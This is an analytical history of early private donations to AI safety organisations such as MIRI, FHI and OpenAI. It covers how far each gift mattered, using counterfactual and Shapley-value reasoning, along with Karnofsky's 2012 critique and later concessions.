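# Which early AI safety donations proved most valuable: later judgments and how far to trust them

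## The early donors, and what it means to judge a past gift

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Between 2000 and 2019, a small group of private donors financed its first organizations: the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky with Brian and Sabine Atkins and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group founded at Oxford in 2005 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), opened at Berkeley in 2016 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Donors, recipients and opponents of the gifts have since tried to work out what the money achieved.

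The early donors feared that humans would lose control to machines. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to found Skype, reasoned that humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent species on it. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), he wrote: "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines." He thought humans would have only one attempt at getting the transition right. Donors also thought that machines with the right aims could do enormous good, and at first the Singularity Institute meant to build one itself. Its declared mission from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy (2017), the largest funder of the later 2010s, took a milder view.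 It expected progress in AI to benefit society on the whole, but worried about unintended consequences and deliberate misuse.

### What the donors gave

The first sums were small, and several came through matching challenges, in which a donor matches what others give, dollar for dollar, up to a limit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 for the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06. He also backed a larger challenge, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) put at $400,000, though it is unclear how much of that was his own money. In December 2010, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software startup, offered $125,000. A month later, MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced that other donors had reached the limit, bringing the total to $250,000 for the year's operations.

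FHI had a steadier start. James Martin gave it its initial money through the Oxford school that bore his name. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history (Sandberg, 2024), the school provided 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016. Private donors supplied a fifth, and the reinsurance company Amlin supplied the rest. Amlin was paying for joint research on systemic risk in its own industry, so its money hardly counts as a gift to AI safety.

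Donations grew in scale in 2015, when Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Siegel reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Open Philanthropy then added money, for reasons explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. OpenAI followed later that year, but it received far less than was announced. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of these donors, describes a $1 billion donation, though this was the amount pledged. OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, put Musk's part at about $38 million, the figure Musk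 also gave when testifying in his suit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Some of the same people also invested in AI companies. Thiel was the first investor in DeepMind, a London company whose mission was to develop artificial general intelligence, and Tallinn was an early one. These investments do not belong in a tally of philanthropy, because investors get shares in return and may profit from them. Tallinn has both invested in and donated to Faculty, another London AI business. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that in January 2018 he gave Faculty cryptocurrency then worth about $434,000 for work on the safety of present-day AI. His investment firm held just under 9% of the company when the article was published.

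| Date | Donor and recipient | Sum | Stated purpose | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel to the Singularity Institute | Match of up to $100,000 | None on record beyond the Institute's mission | Donation | Timelines |
| 2006–12 | James Martin, through the Martin School, to FHI | £1.3 million | Study of long-term, overarching issues | Donation | Sandberg |
| 2007 | Thiel and others to the Singularity Institute | $400,000 challenge | Research on safe, stable self-improving systems | Donation | Boing Boing |
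| 2010 or soon after | Thiel and Tallinn to DeepMind | Unknown | The company's mission: to develop artificial general intelligence | Investment | Campos and Schiff; Kahn |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans to the Singularity Institute | Match of $125,000 | Research, a yearly conference, public education | Donation | MIRI |
| 2012–14 | Martin School to FHI | £1.2 million | Analysis of long-range technological change | Donation | Sandberg |
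| 2015 | Musk to FLI | $10 million | Research to keep AI beneficial | Donation | Siegel |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy to FLI | $1,186,000 | More projects from the same competition | Donation | GiveWell |
| From 2015 | Musk to OpenAI | About $38 million | Safe AI, with widely shared benefits | Donation | Legum |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy to CHAI | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of an academic center for AI safety | Donation | Open Philanthropy |
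| 2016 and 2017 | Open Philanthropy to MIRI | $500,000, then $3.75 million over three years | Work on risks from advanced AI | Donation | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a board seat and a say in safety work | Donation | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to FHI | £1.6 million | General support | Donation | Sandberg |
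| 2018 | Open Philanthropy to FHI | Up to £13.4 million over three years | AI risk, biosecurity, big-picture strategy, training of researchers | Donation | Open Philanthropy |

Most of these figures come from the donors or recipients themselves, and the list has gaps. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* mentions two anonymous cryptocurrency investors who each gave at least $500,000, one in 2017 and the other in 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Top Contributors* covers only people who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be named, and it does not include Brian and Sabine Atkins. It puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving at $1,627,000, about a twentieth of a single Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI. That grant was small compared with what rich people were then giving to AI in general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018)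 counted nine donors since 2015, among them Paul Allen, who put $125 million into his own research institute.

### What a gift changed

The size of a gift is a poor measure of what it achieved. Donors in this field usually judge a gift by its *counterfactual value*, the difference between what happened with the donation and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who wins a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, her grant may have added little, since one of them might have found her results anyway. Similarly, a gift has less counterfactual value if another donor would have given the money otherwise, which is called *funding replacement*.

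Take a gift of $100,000 that pays for a result worth 10 units, in whatever unit the donor cares about, and suppose there was a 60% chance that someone else would have paid. If so, the gift changed nothing. In the other 40% of cases it made the whole difference. The expected counterfactual value is therefore

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 units.

But a donor who would have stepped in and did not need to still has $100,000 to spend. If that money goes to something worth 3 units, the first gift deserves credit for freeing it, and the total rises to 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 units. The first donor has to compare either figure with what else their own $100,000 could have bought.

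The 60% is the hard part to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the donor had kept the money. Open Philanthropy's staff had to make this kind of guess about two grants that they also recommended. When they topped up the FLI competition, they thought it very unlikely that Musk's money would have covered the extra projects, because he had capped it at $6 million for that round. But GiveWell also records that they found it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere. They went ahead partly because they did not want rejection to drive good applicants out of a new field. For CHAI, they knew of no other funder likely to give substantially in the near future, although Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years.

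*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar, which can differ greatly from the average over all dollars. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other sources, most of it already committed, and did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money. The dollars that got the project past that threshold were worth much more than the average dollar. But the next dollar is worth less than average when an organization cannot spend what it has. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described a £6 million commitment up front, with further funds for recruiting staff. The university faculty later froze hiring, and much of the money went unspent.

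So far the example has assumed that the result was good. If it instead did 10 units of harm, the gift's expected value would be minus 4. A grant's *sign* is whether its overall effect was good or harmful, and people in AI safety disagree about the signs of grants as often as about the sizes of their effects. Research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable sooner. Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, an organization in this field that closed one of its main programs over serious doubts about whether it had helped or hurt. Funding replacement reduces blame as well as credit, so defenders of the OpenAI grant argue that without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else.

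One can also judge a gift *ex ante*, by what could be known when the donor gave, or *ex post*, by how things turned out. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI is unusually well suited to *ex ante* judgment because staff wrote down a forecast when they made it. They gave a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

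The two judgments differ most under *hits-based giving*, which means funding many risky projects in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way about OpenAI, where it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Suppose each of ten grants has a 10% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. Each grant is worth 10 units ex ante, but either 100 or zero ex post. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fail. Hindsight misleads partly because a donor who chose well can end up with no successes, while a careless donor can get lucky.

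### Dividing the credit

When several donors fund a project, the counterfactual values of their gifts can add up to more than the project produced. Suppose a project needs $100,000 to produce 10 units of value, and two donors give $50,000 each. The project would not happen without both gifts, so each gift has a counterfactual value of 10 units, and together they add up to 20.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides credit so that the shares sum to the total. Each donor's share is the amount she adds when the donors give one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the first donor gives first, she adds nothing, because half the money buys nothing, and the second donor then adds 10 units. In the reverse order, the first donor adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each donor's share is therefore (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 units.

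Suppose instead that either donor alone would have paid for everything. Each one's counterfactual value is then zero, because the other would have covered the cost, even though the 10 units exist. The Shapley value again gives each donor 5 units, but it has the awkward feature of depending on who is counted. If the original case also counts the researcher, without whom the money would have bought nothing, each of the three gets 3⅓ units. The counterfactual value is still the right quantity for a donor deciding whether to give, provided they can predict what the others will do. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several donors claim credit and somebody wants to add up their claims.

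Matching challenges raise this problem in practice. If Tallinn and Evans would have given only what others matched, and the others gave only because of the match, both sides can claim credit for the full $250,000. The entries for active donors in MIRI's list include "matching funds leveraged", so adding up the list may count some dollars twice.

### Three questions about one gift

Retrospectives on early AI safety funding often conflate three questions, though a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The questions are whether the organization mattered, whether the gift mattered to the organization, and whether the gift was a good decision at the time.

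An organization's research, the people it trained and its influence can all be studied without knowing who funded it. Judging how much a particular gift mattered to it requires knowing its budget and who else was willing to give. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, thinks it hardly possible to exaggerate James Martin's part in starting the institute. Sandberg is a grantee describing a benefactor, but the funding shares support this view. So does Sandberg's observation that academic funders prefer research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, since FHI had neither. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, by contrast, it noted that the lab had significant other sources of money, and it justified the grant mainly by the partnership and the influence that came with it.

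Judging the decision to give requires evidence from the time. In June 2010, a writer on the GiveWell blog argued that artificial intelligence carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. The writer judged the importance of the cause separately from the merits of the gift. Six years later, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the same organization, by then called MIRI, while recording strong reservations about its research agenda. Even if the Institute turned out to matter a great deal, that would not show that GiveWell judged badly in 2010. Showing that would require evidence of what a donor could have learned about the Institute that year and where else the money might have gone.

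## Gifts to the Singularity Institute, later MIRI

MIRI (2024) recalled that the Singularity Institute's founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, a goal MIRI now opposes. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI might have no regard for human values, and he turned the Institute towards the problem of giving it the right ones. He called the goal Friendly AI, and the field now calls the problem *alignment*. The organization has changed course several times since, so donors funded quite different work depending on when they gave.

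### Where the money came from

Brian and Sabine Atkins supported the Institute for its first two years, though the total they gave is not public. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that a series of personal financial problems had forced them to stop. He added that they still thought the Institute well worth helping and would stay on its board. Yudkowsky (2002) quoted the announcement in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* as he looked for someone to replace their support.

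The Institute had been able to take tax-deductible donations only since April 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*). At the end of 2004 it had about $32,000, according to *SIAI*, a 2011 examination of its tax filings. An outsider wrote it while considering whether to donate, and decided in favor of donating.

Thiel's donations, which began with the match of 2005–06, changed the Institute's finances. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. Early in 2011 staff told GiveWell that the Institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, according to the interview notes in Karnofsky (2011). Its costs were about $500,000 a year, so Thiel's gift covered roughly half. That budget paid for four full-time employees, on salaries between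 $36,000 and $80,000, and housing for a group of visiting fellows. Thiel kept giving until 2015, according to Timelines.

Tallinn was a new donor at the time of that interview. Staff said he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none. Fortune (2020) instead traces his fears to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind. The dates fit the staff's version better. Tallinn was publicly raising money for the Institute by December 2010, and he said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he took no part in DeepMind's first investment round. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. MIRI puts his lifetime giving at $1,631,447, within $5,000 of the Thiel Foundation's total, but he gave about half of it in 2020.

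Small donors were important to MIRI, alongside the famous ones. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its history. Soares (2015), its director at the time, reported that 263 of them gave $631,957 in the summer of 2015. That was about 40% of the year's contributions.

The Institute's gross receipts in 2009 were $631,794, against a budget of $541,080. For 2010 onwards, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives yearly totals from the tax filings, shown here in millions of dollars.

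| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
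| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

The organization spent about $53 million over these fifteen years, only $8 million of it before 2017. Most of the money it has ever spent therefore came from later donors. Open Philanthropy alone gave $15.9 million. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

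### Karnofsky's verdict in 2012

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote the 2010 post that judged the Institute a weak opportunity for donors. He had little information. He explained in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he had read two blogs popular with the Institute's supporters and talked to its president, Michael Vassar.

By the 2011 interview, he accepted several of the Institute's premises. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would do enormous good if it came first. But he doubted that this team, working in this way, would make any difference. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff replied that releasing useful advances in AI could speed up the outcome they feared.

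They also told him that they had no immediate plans for more money. This was a month after the Tallinn–Evans challenge had filled up, which suggests that the last dollars of that challenge were worth less than the first. In the discussion under *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, a representative later replied that the interview had not represented the Institute's positions well, and that the Institute had since published a strategic plan.

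Karnofsky set out his full case in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The first of his three objections to the Institute's theory was that a "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster from switching one on above 90%, even if the Institute had an apparently airtight argument that its design was safe and a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages.

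His second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of machine a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*, which would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought that even a very powerful AI could run as a tool, and that the Institute was drawing attention towards agents, the more dangerous design. His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He gave a probability of over 90% that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

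He was equally critical of the organization. He saw few publications, no impressive endorsements of its specific views, and staff who seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009 the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget.

Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the Institute would probably serve its own mission better than giving it money. He thought losing support might push the Institute to improve. He also thought its theoretical work was far more likely to have no effect on the risk of extinction than to have one, but he expected any effect to be harmful. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put their money into a fund for later use. He did not want to cut off the Institute entirely, and thought the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it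 had. He also called reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and generally agreed with it. He thought some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and the rest were mistaken but the Institute had not clearly answered them in writing.

### What he conceded in 2016

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund work on AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained how he had come to support this work.

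His main concession was that he had misread the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that qualified people would have endorsed the Institute's arguments if they were any good, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that many of their colleagues had not thought about the subject, or did not want to look unserious by discussing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the critics he read unpersuasive. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there was no established field of experts on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and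 some of MIRI's staff.

He also became less confident in his distinction between tools and agents. No AI researcher seemed to use it against *Superintelligence*, and newer methods of training AI made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He credited the community around MIRI with "genuine early insight" and a major role in getting people to take the risk seriously. He thought MIRI itself had become a better organization since 2012. He no longer believed that a project needed quick feedback from the world to do much good.

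But Karnofsky did not retract his 2012 advice to withhold money, and he did not endorse MIRI's technical research. He still saw some potential in tool AI. He also still rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success justifies a donation when the stakes are high enough, though he now believed MIRI's leading staff rejected it too. He thought it far from settled whether AI risk would prove important or whether early preparations would look worthwhile.

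He also did not think he had been unreasonable. It did not feel to him that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had held out through stubbornness, bad logic or a wish to avoid low-status company. New observations had persuaded him. He accepted that other people had informed themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. Some of the early donors may have been among them, at least about the importance of the cause.

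Karnofsky was not a neutral judge in 2016. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at FHI, and admitted that a changing social circle had played a small part in his change of mind. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for Open Philanthropy the year before. But Karnofsky had also published a long attack on the Singularity Institute and had some reason not to take it back, which makes his concessions more credible than praise from a constant supporter.

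### The research

The Institute's first projects achieved little. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, but cancelled it two years later. For most of the following decade its people wrote essays and papers, organized conferences and recruited supporters. Muehlhauser shifted its work towards mathematics in 2013, after the Institute had sold its annual conference.

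MIRI's best-received result was "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, which is a small part of how a perfectly reliable reasoner would handle its own ignorance. Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's research when it made its first grant that summer. The following year it gave much more, partly because a machine-learning researcher whom it considered outstanding had reviewed the paper very favorably. It also thought a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement now that it was funding other groups in the field. A few months earlier, Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, had published his own view that other approaches were more promising than MIRI's.

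In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to fear that advanced AI might arrive soon, and they added a new line of research that involved more engineering. From 2018 they kept most new results secret by default, so outsiders had little way to judge them. MIRI later listed this policy among the possible reasons for its disappointing 2019 fundraiser. By 2020 the leaders had judged progress too slow. In its official history, MIRI now writes that its leaders became pessimistic about whether their own research directions or the wider field's would succeed in time, and that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

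Few organizations admit to a failure of that size, so MIRI's admission deserves some weight. But MIRI set itself the very high standard of solving alignment, and research that falls short of that can still produce useful theory. Its verdict also covers everyone else's research as well as its own. The failure of alignment research is a premise of MIRI's current campaign to halt AI development, so the organization has a reason to state it strongly.

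The failed research is weaker evidence against the early gifts than it might seem. MIRI spent $19.5 million from 2017 to 2020, well over twice what it spent in the previous seven years. Thiel had stopped giving by then, and the Atkinses had stopped fifteen years earlier. At the start, they and Tallinn paid mostly for writing and persuasion.

### People, ideas and other donors

Yudkowsky's writing reached many more people than the Institute's research did. Between 2006 and 2009, while on the Institute's payroll, he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, ethics and AI, known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a community blog. The Institute soon described the site as a key place for recruiting, since many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began a Harry Potter novel about a scientifically minded Harry,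 and several of MIRI's larger donors discovered the organization through it.

Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition of their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. This is unusually good evidence that the earliest gifts had an effect, because that edition predates any gifts to the Institute from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy or the large cryptocurrency donors. Surveys of people in the field have since tried to measure how many others the Institute and LessWrong influenced.

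Tallinn has named the Institute as a key source of his views on AI risk, and he later helped found FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Timelines wiki quotes an assessment that the Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in AI risk and in the creation of FLI. If so, the people who paid for the Summit deserve some of the credit for the grants that FLI later made with Musk's money.

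MIRI's influence on Open Philanthropy is harder to judge. Karnofsky first heard of AI risk in 2007 from people in the Institute's circle, and he came to respect some of them, particularly Carl Shulman, who had worked on its research. But he remained unconvinced by their arguments for years. By his own account, *Superintelligence* and the 2015 conference did more to change his mind. He thought the book made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, so MIRI can claim some credit for the ideas, but Bostrom deserves the credit for getting them taken seriously.

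### DeepMind, OpenAI and Thiel's change of view

Some of the Institute's early money went into building AI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to develop general AI, led by the Institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. The Institute soon lost interest in the project, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010.

The Institute's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel probably had far larger effects. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis, one of the three founders, met Thiel and won his backing at the Singularity Summit, which Thiel helped to fund. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, says that Yudkowsky helped make the connection and partly inspired another DeepMind founder. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports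 that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about the different strengths of bishops and knights, and Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, more than his foundation ever gave to the Institute.

DeepMind might have found the money anyway. Hassabis said that he had prepared for that meeting for a year, so he might well have found another way to reach Thiel. But Thiel rarely invested outside Silicon Valley at the time, and a young London company with such a distant goal can't have had many investors to choose from. The introduction may have made the company possible, or it may only have saved the founders some months. Either way, there is a fairly strong case for calling the introduction an effect of donations to the Institute, because they helped pay for the event and for the man who helped make the connection.

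The link to OpenAI is less direct and weaker. Hagey reports that Thiel discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and that these conversations contributed to the founding of OpenAI. The Institute played a part by helping DeepMind at the start and shaping how Thiel thought about AI. Musk, Altman and others had their own reasons for founding a laboratory, and some version of OpenAI might have existed without Thiel's conversations.

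Thiel has since complained that the group he funded turned against technology. Karnofsky, who had watched Thiel speak at Singularity Summits, already had the impression in 2012 that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which conflicted with the Institute's view that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. He guessed that Thiel might be giving to support the Summit, or out of a general interest in ambitious technology, rather than to support the theory of Friendly AI.

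Donors with different aims can therefore agree about everything the Institute did and still disagree about whether the same gift did good or harm. Someone who wants technology to advance faster will count the introduction of DeepMind's founders as the best result of Thiel's donations, and the spread of alarm about AI as a regrettable cost. To someone who fears extinction, the alarm is the main benefit, and DeepMind may be a harm large enough to outweigh it. A safety-minded donor could still welcome DeepMind, reasoning that somebody would have built such a company anyway and that its founders at least took the risks seriously. Thiel's disappointment is evidence that his gift did not do what he wanted, but other donors can learn very little from it about whether the gift did good.

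### From research to public warning

After ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, MIRI shifted its attention to the public. In 2024 it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

This effort centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Some journalists thought it essential, while others dismissed it. MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI made these claims in a fundraising appeal, and itself said it was early to judge the book's impact. The book cost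 far more to produce and promote than it earned.

The appeal was MIRI's first in six years. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve, and it asked for $6 million so that it could cover two years' costs. It sought support mainly for the campaign, with only a small amount of technical research continuing, and did not know how many of its old donors would fund this kind of work. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching funds, bringing the total to a little over half the target. Doubts about the new strategy may explain some of the shortfall, but so may the fact that MIRI already had more than a year's spending in the bank.

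MIRI is still active. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. By the autumn, MIRI was also publishing policy memos, including one that collects Chinese statements supporting international coordination on AI.

Gifts made before 2010 deserve only a little of the credit or blame for all this. MIRI says support it received in 2020 and 2021 meant it did not need to fundraise for six years, so most of the money behind the book came from people who gave a decade or more after Thiel's first match. Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop, in December 2013. MIRI turned to campaigning in response to slow research and ChatGPT, neither of which a donor in 2005 could have foreseen.

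Without the early gifts, MIRI might not have existed to write the book, but the same is true of the later gifts that kept it going. Yudkowsky had also been writing about superhuman AI since 1996, four years before the institute existed, so he would surely have gone on writing in some form. The early donors paid for his time, a conference and a small staff. They can most plausibly take credit for what followed within a few years, above all LessWrong and the meeting between Hassabis and Thiel. Even there, the Atkinses deserve less credit than Thiel, since they had stopped giving four years before the first Summit.

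## Gifts to the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. Part of it paid to start FHI. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, heard of Martin's plans through a fellow philosopher and made his case to the university's development office. The first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. With extensions it reached £1.3 million by 2012, less than 2% of Martin's gift.

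Sandberg lists what FHI received in its first decade, leaving out research grants from public bodies.

| Source | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1,300,000 |
| Martin School, program on future technology | 2012–14 | £1,200,000 |
| A private donor's supplement to that program | 2012–14 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–16 | £900,000 |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
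| Total | | £4,385,000 |

The total falls to about £4.2 million if the £760,000 already includes the £225,000. The university put Open Philanthropy's 2018 offer at up to £13.3 million over three years. If FHI had spent all of it on schedule, that would have been about £4.4 million a year, as much as all these earlier funders had provided in a decade.

### What the early money paid for

At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. His staff had temporary contracts and an ugly office, but they did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic way. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, spoke. Bostrom also co-edited a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with chapters on dangers from asteroid impacts to nuclear war. Few academics had treated these dangers as a single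 subject before.

FHI also helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog, in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of it, so FHI's first funders share the credit for LessWrong with the Singularity Institute's donors.

The most important result, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, took longer. He began it in 2009 as a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. He circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at FHI's first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also spoke. A study group at FHI discussed the work as he wrote it, and the book came out in 2014.

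The money behind this book is unusually easy to trace. A few months before it appeared, Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at FHI, interviewed the institute's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put the annual budget at about £700,000, with more than 80% coming from two large projects. One of them paid Bostrom's salary and was due to end in August 2015. This was almost certainly the Oxford Martin School's program, since the school dates the end of its funding to 2015, while Amlin's continued into 2016. Most researchers at FHI worked under fairly substantial constraints from their funders, but Bostrom could spend almost all his time on what he thought most important.

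Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. It also helped change Karnofsky's mind about the subject. Beckstead, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, investigated Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI. He considered the book FHI's most significant output, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). Beckstead was a former colleague, but Gates and Altman had no such tie to FHI. FHI's income rose substantially after the book. The European Research Council gave it €2 million, and FHI researchers won $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 competition.

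Bostrom would probably have written about superintelligence anyway. He had published on it in 1998 and on existential risk in 2002, before FHI existed. But in an ordinary lectureship he would have had less time to write and fewer colleagues to test his arguments on, so *Superintelligence* would most likely have come out some years later. Even a short delay would have mattered, because the book came out only months before Musk's gift to FLI and the conference in early 2015 that impressed Karnofsky.

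### What restricted money cost

From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters. Sandberg concedes that researchers may have written a fair number of them to satisfy funders. The first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money. The staff delivered what they had promised and tried to keep some time free for the questions that really interested them. Funders' demands also affected hiring, since FHI needed people whose work other academics would recognize.

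Amlin's money was tied even more closely to the funder's needs. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether a flaw in those models could make many companies fail at once. The work produced a system for scoring this risk in 2015. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed the research to another Oxford institute.

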